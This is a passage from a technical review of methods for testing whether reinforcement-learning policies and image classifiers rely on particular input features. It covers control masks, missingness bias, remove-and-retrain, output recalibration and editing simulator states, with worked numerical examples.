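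Removing the salient segments did the most damage, as expected, but removing randomly scattered squares did more damage than removing the salient squares. Balasubramanian and Feizi's explanation is that the scattered squares look like a maze or a crossword. Someone who used scattered squares as the control for a solid mask could therefore wrongly conclude that the salient region hardly mattered. For the same reason, the moved mask in *See like a Robot* is a better control than the scattered pixels.

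No control mask matches the test mask in every respect. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) lists whether the mask covers object or background, how isolated the masked pixels are, and how many there are, and notes that nobody can change one of these without changing the others. It helps to use many control regions, chosen before looking at any results. With 19 controls, the test mask has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest effect by luck, provided the test region is otherwise like the control regions.

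The replacement in the control region should also change the observation about as much as the replacement of the feature does. Suppose the control region is a wall that never varies. A patch of wall copied from another episode is identical to the original, so the action can't change, and the researcher learns nothing about the distortion that copied patches cause elsewhere.

Shi and colleagues blocked OpenVLA's internal connections to its prompt while it generated actions, and average success fell by 70.5 points. As a control, they blocked only the newline token, which lowered it by only 0.4 points. This shows that blocking a token isn't always harmful, but the control blocked one token and a prompt has many. A closer match would block an equal number of unimportant tokens.

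The control feature may also matter to the policy, in which case the comparison understates the effect of the test mask. The safest control is a feature known to have been useless during training, like the random hint pixels that Greydanus and colleagues added to some agents' screens.

### Missingness bias

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studied this distortion in ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. On intact photographs, the network's predictions were spread roughly evenly over the possible classes. When the researchers divided each photograph into small square patches and blacked out half of them at random, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

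The order in which patches were removed made little difference, and the predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches went first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated in meaning to the original ones. Filling the patches with the average colour or random colours gave similar results, while blurring them or using very large patches reduced the bias.

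A vision transformer was affected much less. It turns each patch of the image into a token that also records the patch's position, and then lets the tokens exchange information. To remove a patch, Jain and colleagues dropped its token instead of replacing the patch with a black square. The transformer's predictions stayed evenly spread and mostly unchanged even with large parts of the image missing. This was partly due to the architecture, because a transformer given black squares also outperformed the ResNet, though it did worse than with dropped tokens.

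Transformers aren't immune, however. The brain-scan classifier that missed a visible tumour when black squares covered other parts of the scan was a transformer. Sridhar and colleagues, who tested it and propose correcting the bias by recalibrating the network's outputs, write the bias as

$$\text{bias}(f)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathrm{Class}(f(x'))\big]\ \Big\|\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Class}(f(x))\big]\Big).$$

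Here $x$ is a clean input, $x'$ is a randomly masked one, and $\mathrm{Class}$ is a list with 1 for the predicted class and 0 for all others. The two averages are therefore how often each class is predicted on masked and on clean inputs. Sridhar and colleagues credit this measure to Jain and colleagues, who used the entropy of the predicted classes instead. The two measures are closely related, since the KL divergence equals $\ln K$ minus the entropy of the masked predictions when clean predictions are spread evenly over $K$ classes.

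Policies rarely choose their actions equally often, so the KL divergence suits them better. Let $\bar p_{\text{clean}}(a)$ be the share of recorded observations on which the policy chooses action $a$, and $\bar p_{\text{mask}}(a)$ the share after masking. The bias is

$$B=\sum_a \bar p_{\text{mask}}(a)\,\ln\frac{\bar p_{\text{mask}}(a)}{\bar p_{\text{clean}}(a)}.$$

If a Pong policy normally chooses up, stay and down in 40%, 20% and 40% of states, and masking changes this to 20%, 60% and 20%, then $B\approx0.38$. If masking instead swaps "up" and "down" in every state, the action changes in 80% of states but $B$ is zero. A researcher should therefore report the share of changed actions as well.

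$B$ can also be large because the policy relies on the ball and staying put is an appropriate response when the ball is masked, so $B$ measures distortion only when it is calculated from control masks. Small samples also inflate it. With 18 possible actions and 500 separate states for each set of frequencies, chance alone gives a $B$ of about 0.03. If masking produces an action that never occurred on clean inputs, $B$ is infinite unless the researcher adds a small count to every action.

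Jain and colleagues also looked for distortion in outputs that the mask shouldn't affect. They covered the people in 21,634 photographs and compared the other objects in each network's output before and after. The ResNet's list of objects changed more than the transformer's. Some change may be legitimate, because a person holding an object is a clue to what it is.

### Other values and larger masks

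Trying several replacement values shows whether the effect has a consistent direction. If a Pong policy follows the opponent's paddle, raising the paddle's height in the input should make "up" more likely, and lowering it should make "down" more likely. If the altered input merely disrupts the policy, the policy may choose "stay" more often whatever the height. Lin and colleagues used the same reasoning when they gave a robot policy images that contradicted its instructions.

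Fixed colours have no such natural order, but results from different colours should at least agree. Jain and colleagues used LIME to explain the same ResNet predictions with eight fill colours. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the regions rated most important, and the overlap was barely higher than for random explanations. A researcher who tried only one colour would have seen a tidy map and missed this disagreement.

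Masks can also grow in steps. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, covers 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the target object, and adds four schedules that hide the object during only part of the task. Averaged over these eight settings, the success of $\pi_{0.5}$ fell by 3.8 points. If none of the settings improved success, no single one can have lowered it by more than about 30 points. Painting over or blacking out the target lowered the same policy's success by far more in Shi and colleagues' experiments, so the benchmark's partial masks probably don't explain the whole discrepancy. The two sets of experiments may also differ in their fills, tasks and camera views.

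Masking the gripper or the places where objects touch reduced performance far more. $\pi_{0.5}$ lost 49.7 points, and OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, lost 80.8 points. *LIBERO-VPro* interprets this as reliance on fine visual detail near the point of contact. That is plausible, but the drop could also occur because a robot arm without a visible hand looks very strange, and the averages don't separate the two explanations. The paper is more cautious about small effects, warning that a policy may succeed with a hidden object because it remembers where the object usually is, or because another camera or a non-visual cue supplies the information.

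Sridhar and colleagues found that missingness bias depends strongly on the share of the input that is masked, so an effect that grows with the mask is not evidence of reliance on its own. A researcher needs a control mask for each size of test mask. If the policy relies on a single object, the gap between test and control masks should widen as the mask covers more of the object, then level off once the object is hidden. A gap that keeps widening suggests that the larger mask is hiding something else that matters to the policy, or that the controls are poorly matched.

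### How unusual the masked inputs are

The detector that Slack and colleagues used to fool LIME and SHAP also has an honest use. A researcher can train a classifier on equal numbers of real and masked observations, and then test it on episodes it has never seen. An accuracy of 50% means that it can't tell them apart. The best accuracy that any classifier could reach is

$$\frac12+\frac12\,d_{\mathrm{TV}},$$

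where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In the braking example where the sensor and light always agree, marginal sampling of the light makes them disagree half the time. The best classifier labels every disagreement as masked. It is right about all the real observations and half the masked ones, so its accuracy is 75% and $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is 0.5.

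This distance limits how much masking can change the policy's overall behaviour. If the best possible accuracy is 52%, then $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is 0.04, and masking can't change the frequency of any action by more than 4 percentage points. Actions in individual states may still change in ways that cancel out. A trained classifier may also miss a real difference, so an accuracy of 52% suggests that the distance is small but doesn't prove it.

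High accuracy is equally hard to interpret. A classifier can spot a grey rectangle almost every time even if the policy ignores it. If the classifier scores 100% on both test and control masks, the researcher can't tell which masks distort the input more.

Nearest-neighbour distance measures how unusual a masked observation is. For each masked observation, the researcher finds the most similar recorded observation from another episode and measures the distance to it. Dividing this distance by the typical nearest-neighbour distance between real observations gives a ratio, which is close to 1 if the masked observation is ordinary.

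Distances between raw pixels can mislead. On a black screen with brightness from 0 to 1, moving a white ball of 2 by 2 pixels to an impossible position changes eight pixels by 1, for a distance of $\sqrt8\approx2.8$. A grey patch of 16 by 16 pixels on empty background changes 256 pixels by 0.5, for a distance of 8. The patch is almost three times as unusual by this measure, even though the ball's position is impossible. Comparing the network's internal activity may work better, although in experiments the distance of that activity from normal data hasn't identified harmful interventions.

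### The same mask on policies from other seeds

If policies trained from different seeds agree on real observations but disagree on masked ones, training probably didn't determine their response to the mask. Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, provide a way to measure this. For $N$ agents, their score is

$$R=1-\frac{\mathrm{JSD}}{\log_2 N},$$

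where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far several distributions differ from one another. For agents that always choose a single action, it equals the entropy of their votes in bits. If nine of ten agents choose "up" and one chooses "stay", the entropy is 0.47 and $R$ is 0.86. An even split between the two actions gives 0.70.

Scores on this scale aren't comparable between games with different numbers of actions, because ten agents with only three actions to choose from can't score below 0.53. For policies that choose at random, the published procedure samples one action from each agent, so ten identical copies of a policy that tosses a coin would score only about 0.72. Comparing the full action probabilities avoids the sampling problem.

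Avery and colleagues trained agents with eight algorithms on three Atari games. For each algorithm, they compared ten agents' actions on 30 states from a game played by an eleventh agent, before and after changes such as removing a shelter in Space Invaders. These changes alter the game as well as the picture, but the same comparison works for masks. Agents with high game scores often disagreed, and the best algorithms typically produced less consistent agents than middling ones. Some barely trained agents agreed almost perfectly because they all repeated one default action.

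Seeds often disagree even on ordinary observations, so the relevant measure is how much $R$ falls when the mask is applied. A large fall under grey patches and almost none under recorded values would suggest that the grey itself caused the fall. A fall under both could mean that the seeds learned different cues, like McCoy and colleagues' language models, which differed in how they handled swapped sentences.

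Agreement between networks doesn't rule out an artefact either. Jain and colleagues found missingness bias in several convolutional architectures, including ResNet-18, VGG-16 and InceptionV3. A network trained to recognise crosswords may well classify an image masked with scattered black squares as one, whatever its seed.

A cheaper warning sign is the variance of the predictions across several models,

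$$U(x)=\mathrm{Var}_m\big[f_m(y=k\mid x)\big],$$

where $f_m(y=k\mid x)$ is the probability that model $m$ gives to class $k$. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested this on four tabular datasets with five types of model. Where the variance was high, explanations changed more under small disturbances of the input and were also less faithful to the model. Image classification gave similar results. For a policy, a researcher could calculate the variance of the originally chosen action's probability, on the masked observation, across seeds. This extends the method, because Mikriukov and colleagues measure uncertainty at the input they want to explain and not at its masked versions.

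### An invented audit

Suppose a policy plays a driving game from images, and a researcher wants to know whether the policy uses the patch of the screen showing a rival car. The game and all the numbers are invented. The control regions are patches of the same size showing drifting clouds. The researcher replaces each patch with either grey or a patch sampled from recordings of other episodes, and tests 500 states per condition, each from a separate episode.

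| Replacement | Action changes, rival car | Action changes, clouds | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 40% | 31% | 9 points | 3.0 points |
| Sampled | 22% | 4% | 18 points | 2.0 points |

With $p_t$ and $p_c$ for the shares of changed actions on the target and the controls, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{500}+\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{500}}.$$

The standard error is $\sqrt{0.00048+0.00043}\approx0.030$ for grey patches and $\sqrt{0.00034+0.00008}\approx0.020$ for sampled ones, so the differences are about 3 and 9 standard errors from zero. The formula assumes that each condition uses different states. If all the conditions used the same 500 states, the researcher would need to count the states where only one of the two masks changed the action, and the standard error would usually be smaller.

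The researcher can conclude that masking the rival car changes the action more often than masking clouds, with either replacement. The 40% figure alone would have been very misleading, because grey patches change the action in 31% of states even when they cover clouds. The sampled replacements give much better evidence because they rarely change the action when applied to the control regions. Strictly, the policy also functionally depends on the clouds, because replacing them sometimes changes its action.

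Subtraction puts the share of states where the car's information matters at 9% for grey patches and 18% for sampled patches, but it assumes that the artefact and the loss of information never affect the same state. If they occur independently, and the artefact is as common on the car as on the clouds, the share $g$ satisfies $1-(1-0.31)(1-g)=0.40$ for grey patches, so $g\approx0.13$. The same calculation for sampled patches gives 0.19. Depending on how much the two effects overlap, the grey result is compatible with any share from 9% to 40%.

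Masking the target may also produce a worse artefact than masking the control. A grey square in the middle of the road could look like an obstacle, but one in the sky could not. Similarly, a car copied from another episode may end up halfway through a crash barrier, while a copied cloud looks fine almost anywhere. The 4% from the clouds doesn't measure that problem. The researcher could look for it by training the classifier separately on the two kinds of sampled replacement, or by sampling cars that fit the rest of the scene.

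The audit also does not show what the policy uses the car for, whether the changed actions would make it lose the race, or whether it learned to respond to cars during training.

### Why criteria for explanations disagree

The audit tests a region by masking it and observing the effect. Researchers also judge explanations by masking everything else, or by checking how well the importance scores predict the effect of each removal. Which explanation of an output is best can depend on the criterion. Shanklin and colleagues demonstrate this with a four-feature model that gives a score of 20 when all the features are present. Removing each feature on its own lowers that score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. The table compares three explanations, each a list of importance scores.

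| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Two highest | Mean squared error for single removals | Model's score with only those two kept | Model's score with those two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | 1 |

The first explanation predicts single removals perfectly. The second is best by sufficiency, which rewards choosing two features that support a high score without the others. The third is best by comprehensiveness, which rewards a large drop when the chosen features are removed. Removing feature 3 alone lowers the score by only 2 points and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19, because each can largely make up for the loss of the other. The sensor and the light can also make up for each other in the policy that brakes if either is on.

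Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: which inputs to compare, which response counts in an explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that these choices must depend on the explanation's purpose, because the general demand for accuracy can't settle them. For example, an engineer worried about one sensor failing should care about single removals, while someone who wants to run a robot with only its wrist camera should care about sufficiency.

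That is convincing for their example, where the model is fully specified and no input is out of distribution. In a trained network, distortion can add to the disagreement. Missingness bias is likely to affect a sufficiency test more than a comprehensiveness test, because a sufficiency test masks most of the input and a comprehensiveness test usually masks much less.

Distortion from masking can sometimes hide the differences a test is meant to measure. Jain and colleagues removed the patches that different LIME explanations rated most important and counted how often the prediction changed. When they blacked out patches for a ResNet, its own explanation did about as well as one from another seed, one from a transformer, and a random one. When they dropped tokens from a transformer, its own explanation clearly did best, followed by the one from another seed. The random explanation was a control,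 and it showed that the ResNet test couldn't separate good explanations from bad ones. Another criterion that relied on blacked-out patches wouldn't have solved this problem.

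## Retrain or recalibrate the policy with the feature missing

Control masks measure how much an unfamiliar input disturbs a policy, but they don't make the input familiar. Training the network on observations with the feature missing can do this, so that its response to a masked observation no longer depends on how it happens to extrapolate. However, training also changes the network, so the result may not apply to the original policy.

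### Retraining from scratch

The best-known procedure is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They designed it to test methods that score the importance of pixels:

1. Train an image classifier and score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, say 50% of each image, with the average colour.
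3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times, then repeat steps 2 and 3 for other percentages.

If the scoring method is good, the new classifier should do badly. To test whether a policy relies on a single feature, a researcher can skip the scoring, set the feature to a constant in every observation, train a new policy and compare its returns with the original policy's.

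On the ImageNet photographs, a standard network was 76.68% accurate. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut this to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The unfamiliarity of the altered images may explain only part of the gap between 0.5% and 63.53%, because the new networks may have learned to use the remaining pixels in ways that the original never did. The gap therefore also includes any real reliance the original network had on pixels it could have learned to do without.

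### A feature can be used without being needed

Suppose the car with a sensor $A$ and a warning light $B$ should brake exactly when $A$ is 1. The table shows how often the best possible policy acts correctly after retraining.

| Inputs the new policy receives | $A$ and $B$ always agree | They disagree in 5% of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 100% |
| $A$ only | 100% | 100% |
| $B$ only | 100% | 95% |
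| Neither | 50% | 50% |

When two features always agree, removing either one and retraining doesn't hurt performance, even though any policy that works must read at least one of them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, and they look for a sudden drop as they remove more features. Such a drop would show that the pair matters, but not which of the two the original policy reads.

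With 5% disagreements, the result can be misleading. A policy that reads only the light is right 95% of the time, and retraining without the light raises this to 100%, even though the original policy depended entirely on the light.

The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR contain a subtler case. Each of 16 features has the form

$$x_i=\frac{a_i z}{10}+d_i\eta+\frac{\epsilon_i}{10},$$

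and the task is to tell whether $z$ is positive. For 12 of the features $a_i$ is zero, so they count as uninformative. When the researchers removed these 12 first, the accuracy of a fitted linear model fell quickly, while retrained models lost nothing until the informative features began to go. Hooker and colleagues take the quick fall as an error of testing without retraining. But if the small noise $\epsilon_i$ is independent across features, the least-squares weights are proportional to

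$$a_i-d_i\,\frac{\sum_j a_jd_j}{0.01+\sum_j d_j^2},$$

which is generally not zero when $a_i$ is. The model uses the 12 features to subtract the shared noise $\eta$ from the other four, so it genuinely relies on them. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. The 12 features are used but not needed.

Something similar probably happens in Pong, where some agents used the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height. An agent trained without the paddle could presumably learn to use the ball itself, and it would then seem from retraining that the paddle had never mattered.

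Inferring from a fall in return after retraining that the original policy used the feature is safer than inferring from an unchanged return that it didn't. A policy that performs better than any policy could without the feature must be using it. The fall is therefore evidence of use, as long as the retrained policy is close to the best possible without the feature and the fall isn't due to poor training.

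The choice of performance measure can also reverse the result, as it did for the Pong imitators that saw their previous action. De Haan and colleagues cite a similar case from a driving game. Imitators without a record of the car's past positions predicted demonstrations less accurately than those with one, but drove almost twice as far and needed less than half as many interventions. A comparison of policies should therefore use rollouts.

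### Masks that give away the answer

ROAR's masks differ from image to image, so their shape can carry information that the retrained network learns to use. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with handwritten digits. A method called L2X trains one network to select pixels and another to classify the digit from those pixels alone. With a single pixel per image, the pair was 96.0% accurate, because the first network recognised the digit and encoded it in the position of the selected pixel. A network retrained by ROAR on such selections could learn the same code.

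Their remedy, EVAL-X, is a separate evaluation model trained on inputs in which each feature is hidden with probability 0.5, regardless of the content, so the pattern of hidden features contains no code for it to learn. Given L2X's selected pixels, EVAL-X was 11.4% accurate, close to guessing. In a small problem, its evaluations were similar to those from 2,048 separately trained models, one for each subset of features. However, EVAL-X trains on digit images with about 392 of 784 pixels visible, with a standard deviation of 14, so an image with one visible pixel is far outside its training distribution too. The result for L2X is still convincing, because one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, but an evaluator for such extreme cases should train on widely varying amounts of missing input.

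ROAR also favours solid masks. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred importance maps before using them, which can't add information about the classifier. The blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The comparisons share three datasets, so they aren't independent, but the direction is clear. Results with random masks help explain the improvement. With half of each bird photograph hidden, retrained networks were 71% accurate if the missing pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed a rectangle, although neither mask depended on any classifier. This supports the remark in *GANMEX* (2020) that ROAR is more informative about the key features of the dataset than about a particular model.

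If a grey patch covers the opponent's paddle and moves with it, a retrained policy can still infer the paddle's position from the patch. Hiding the same sensor in every observation doesn't leak information this way, because the mask never changes.

### Training on randomly masked copies

In counterfactual training, Hase and colleagues trained a single network on both complete and masked inputs. For each batch of texts, they added a copy of every text with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random, and kept the original label. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. The network that does the task can then also respond to masked inputs. Hase and colleagues object that EVAL-X, which uses a separate network for masked inputs, may not reflect the model people want to explain.

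This advantage exists only if people use the network that was trained on masked copies. Someone who already has an ordinary policy would be studying a different one, as Hase and colleagues' argument about familiar masks implies. The difference can be large. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, Hase and colleagues used random search to look for the words whose removal most reduced a network's confidence. Removing those words lowered confidence by 55.8 points in ordinary networks and 31.6 points in networks trained on masked copies. The researchers attribute such differences to the ordinary networks' unfamiliarity with masked text. But training on masked copies also teaches a network to answer from whatever words remain, so it may really depend less on any particular word.

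The braking example has the same problem. If the sensor and light always agree, training on masked copies teaches the policy to brake when either one is 1 and the other is hidden. Masking the light then has no effect, even if the policy gives it a lot of weight when both are visible.

This training also doesn't reliably stop a policy from using a misleading cue when the cue is present. De Haan and colleagues tested it on policies trained by imitation, whose observations included the previous action. It helped in two simple control tasks but in only one of three Atari games.

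Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) adapt the idea to an existing network in *F-Fidelity*. They fine-tune a copy on inputs with up to a fixed share missing, and never hide more than that share in a test. If the limit is 10% and the region of interest covers 40% of the input, each test hides a random quarter of the region. This keeps the test inputs similar to those used in fine-tuning, but the other three quarters of the region may contain the same information, so a small effect doesn't show that the region is unimportant. Fine-tuning may also have made the copy rely on different features, even if it still agrees with the original on every complete observation.

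### One policy for every subset of features

De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of features. Let $G$ be a list with a 1 for each visible feature and a 0 for each hidden one. The policy for that subset is

$$\pi_G(o)=f(o\odot G,\ G),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its entry in $G$. The network also receives $G$ itself, so it can distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value really is zero. Training draws $G$ at random. The researchers then ran policies for different subsets to find the one with the highest return. In the two control tasks this took tens of episodes and correctly excluded the previous action.

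The method needs features that it can hide separately. When de Haan and colleagues mixed together the inputs of one control task, the final reward fell from −137 to −145. When the search relied on asking the expert, mixing the inputs lowered the reward from −140 to −165. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) disputes that the features must be disentangled, but still assumes that each input keeps the same meaning from step to step.

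Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, use such a network to detect causal confusion in reinforcement learning, which occurs when a policy relies on something that merely accompanies the right cue. Their test has five steps:

1. Find critical states, where the policy's predicted return is higher than in any state it could reach next.
2. Train a policy for many subsets of features, drawing one subset for each episode.
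3. In each critical state, set one feature to a different value, and keep the result if it occurs at most once in the recordings.
4. Run the original policy and each subset policy from the altered state for a few steps.
5. Flag the critical state if some subset policy earns a much higher return than the original.

The comparison in step 5 is needed because the change may have made the task impossible, in which case every policy fails. It also partly avoids the objection to retraining, because the original policy is still the one being tested and the new policies only show what performance was achievable.

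Gajcin and Dusparic tried this on a taxi game in which a description of the passenger usually predicts the destination. They trained a confused policy by randomising the destination it received, which forced it to use the description. The test flagged 4 of 16 critical states, all drop-offs. In a traffic game, they tested a policy that copied the car ahead and ignored the traffic light. The test flagged one of two critical states, in which the other car ran a red light. It flagged no states for policies trained to use the right features.

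These checks are useful, but the researchers planted the confusion and made it extreme. They trained only 4 of the 32 possible subsets for the taxi and 3 of 64 for the traffic game, and extracted the problematic parts of the state space by hand. A real audit might not include the subset that reveals the problem. In the taxi game, the subset network was also twice as wide as the original and had a much larger store of experience, which could improve its return for reasons unrelated to the hidden feature. The subset policy that receives every feature is a good control for this. If it also beats the original, hiding a feature can't explain the whole advantage.

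### Correcting the outputs of a frozen policy

MCal, from Sridhar and colleagues, leaves the network alone and corrects its outputs. Let $z$ be the network's $m$ output scores before their conversion to probabilities. The corrected scores are

$$R(z)=Wz+b,$$

where the matrix $W$ and the list $b$ minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CrossEntropy}\big(R(f(x')),\ \mathrm{Class}(f(x))\big)\big].$$

The notation is the same as in their bias formula, so the target is the network's own prediction on the clean input. The correction has $m^2+m$ parameters, only 12 for a policy with three actions and 342 for one with 18. The fitting problem is convex, so any local optimum is global. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of the input that is masked.

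On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, they report that MCal consistently reduced missingness bias, the shift in predictions caused by masking. MCal didn't harm accuracy on clean inputs, and it often did better than retraining on masked inputs, which left a bias of 0.0007 on brain scans but 0.17 on a set of medical exam questions. They conclude that the bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the network's outputs.

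MCal's training target is a problem because it teaches the corrected model to repeat its clean prediction even when the hidden feature was the reason for that prediction. The target is right for the toy policy with a status light that was always on. Switching the light off changes every action by the same amount, $-c$, so adding $c$ back removes the artefact whatever the random seed.

We can apply the same kind of correction to a car that brakes when its signal exceeds 0.5. The sensor and the light always match, both are on half the time, and the mask sets the light to 0.

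| Braking signal | Masked signal at $(1,1)$ | Masked signal at $(0,0)$ | Actions changed before correction | Actions changed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| $0.3A+0.7B$ | 0.3 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| $0.01A+0.99B$ | 0.01 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| $B$ | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The correction scales 0.3 or 0.01 up to 1, so a policy that gets 99% of its signal from the light looks the same as one that never uses it. More generally, MCal can hide a real effect whenever a linear correction can recover the clean action from the masked outputs. Any difference left after the correction mainly reflects information missing from those outputs, not how much the policy used the feature.

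As published, MCal is less prone to this because it fits each correction to random masks all over the input, so it can't tailor the correction to one feature. The risk is greatest when a researcher fits it to the mask under test. It would be safer to fit $W$ and $b$ on control masks alone and then apply them unchanged to the test mask. The correction could then account for the general effects of masking without compensating for the missing feature, although it would help only if the control and test masks distort the outputs similarly.

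The game agents trained with hint pixels would be a good test of the correction. It should remove any effect of masking random hints but preserve the effect of masking hints that encode an expert's move. Sridhar and colleagues measured bias, accuracy and explanation scores, which don't directly show whether the correction preserves a known dependence.

*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) proposes a more cautious correction, ReCalX. It divides all the output scores by a single number, which depends on the share of the input that is masked. This changes the network's confidence but never the order of its predictions, so if masking changes the action, ReCalX can't hide or repair that change. Decker and colleagues warn that arbitrary corrections could distort the behaviour a researcher wants to explain,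 and they require a correction to preserve the information in the masked outputs about the right answer. That requirement isn't enough, because scaling 0.3 up to 1 preserves all the information and still hides the light's effect.

### Cost and variation in reinforcement learning

Retraining a policy takes a lot of compute. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) trained each policy for 25 million steps and used ten seeds per method and game. At that scale, testing one feature in one game takes 250 million steps for the new policies alone. Testing ten features one at a time takes 2.5 billion steps, and testing all 1,024 subsets of them takes 256 billion. A single network for all subsets could be trained in far fewer steps, but in 25 million steps it would train on each subset for only about 24,000.

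Returns also vary between training runs. If their standard deviation across seeds is 10% of the mean return, the standard error of the difference between two groups of $n$ policies each is $10\%\times\sqrt{2/n}$. This is 6.3% with five seeds per group and 4.5% with ten, so even ten are too few to detect a 5% loss reliably. A new policy may also compensate by visiting different states. For example, a robot without joint readings could learn to keep its arm in view of the camera and achieve the same return.

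Retraining from scratch therefore makes most sense for a designer with a fast simulator who wants to know whether a sensor is worth its cost. Training on masked copies suits a policy that isn't yet in use, especially if it must work with failed sensors. The mask should stay on for whole episodes, because a policy with memory could otherwise recover the missing value from earlier steps. ReCCoVER requires a short list of features, a suspected misleading cue and an environment that the researcher can start from altered states.

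If researchers can't retrain the policy, they can correct its outputs using only recorded observations and the policy's outputs. MCal is easier to apply here than ReCalX, which fits its corrections to correct labels that reinforcement learning doesn't provide. If the actions are continuous, the researchers have to replace the cross-entropy with a squared error. They should report results both with and without the correction, because an effect that disappears after correction may have been an artefact or a real dependence that the correction learned to undo.

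## Change the environment instead of the observation

Retraining makes masked observations familiar but replaces the policy with a new one. If the policy acts in a simulator, a researcher can keep the policy and edit the simulator's state instead. The simulator stores a state $s$, such as the positions of a ball and two paddles, and a program $F$ turns it into the observation $o=F(s)$. Masking alters the observation after $F$ produces it, so the policy receives $F(s)_{i\leftarrow v}$. Editing the state to $s'$ before $F$ runs gives the policy $F(s')$.

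When a researcher edits the simulator's state, the simulator updates everything that depends on the edited part. Changing the angle of a simulated robot's wrist changes the joint reading and both camera views together, whereas painting a patch over one camera image changes only that view. Edits also persist, so if the researcher moves the opponent's paddle in Pong, the opponent keeps reacting to the ball from the new position. But an edit, like a mask, still sets the feature to some value, and the simulator can draw states that never occur in play, so an edited observation may still be off-distribution.

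### Simulators that researchers can edit

The code of the original Atari games isn't public. *Toybox* (2019) presents editable rewrites of three of them. Three training algorithms performed about as well on the rewrites as on the originals. Blüml and colleagues instead overwrite the original game's memory while it runs, and have made more than 220 variations of over 30 games this way.

In small environments, a researcher can try every nearby edit. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this for a taxi game whose state consists of the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. Its algorithm changes the state one unit at a time and queries the policy until it has found all the connected states where the policy chooses the same action and the nearest ones where it chooses a different action. When a trained taxi was about to pick up its passenger, only three states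 shared that action, and they differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi one square or the passenger to another stop changed the action. When another taxi was driving south towards its passenger, 125 states shared the action.

Such a search doesn't depend on a single replacement value, although Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that some of the edited states might never occur in normal play.

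### Turning a saliency map into a testable claim

Atrey and colleagues used editable games to test what people infer from saliency maps. They first searched 90 papers and found 46 claims, from 11 papers, that cited saliency maps as evidence about agents' behaviour. All 46 treated a highlighted region as something the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of the behaviour. Only three came with further evidence.

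One of the three concerned an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game. Visualisations suggested that it hadn't learned to surface when its oxygen ran low, and in further games it mostly died of suffocation. The other two came from a single paper in which researchers altered the screen. When they added a pellet beside Ms. Pac-Man's usual route, the agent didn't eat it. In Space Invaders, an agent that always shot from the left kept doing so after they inverted the enemy formation.

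Some of the other claims are hard to test at all, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed form:

*{Concepts X} are salient, so the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.*

In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the claim becomes that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel through them and therefore steers the ball towards it. This is an improvement because it predicts that if the tunnel moves, the agent should steer the ball towards its new position. Experiments on the game can't observe the agent's representation of the tunnel directly, so they can test for it only through such predictions.

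They also divide interventions into three kinds:

| Kind | Pixels change | Game state changes | Concept under study changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Adding noise that people can't see |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moving the player somewhere else |

Most masks are distortions. A fat-hand intervention changes more than the researcher intended, and whether an edit is fat-handed depends on the claim being tested. For example, moving the player in Amidar would be a poor way to test how it responds to one enemy, because the move changes its distance from all five enemies.

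A "semantics-preserving" change keeps the game's meaning as people understand it. A mirrored Breakout screen means the same to a person, but a network that nearly always dug its tunnel on one side may never have encountered the mirror image.

### The tunnel and the enemies

For their three case studies, Atrey and colleagues trained agents on Toybox versions of Breakout and Amidar. They made saliency maps by masking whole objects, blurring small regions, and calculating how steeply the network's output changed with each pixel.

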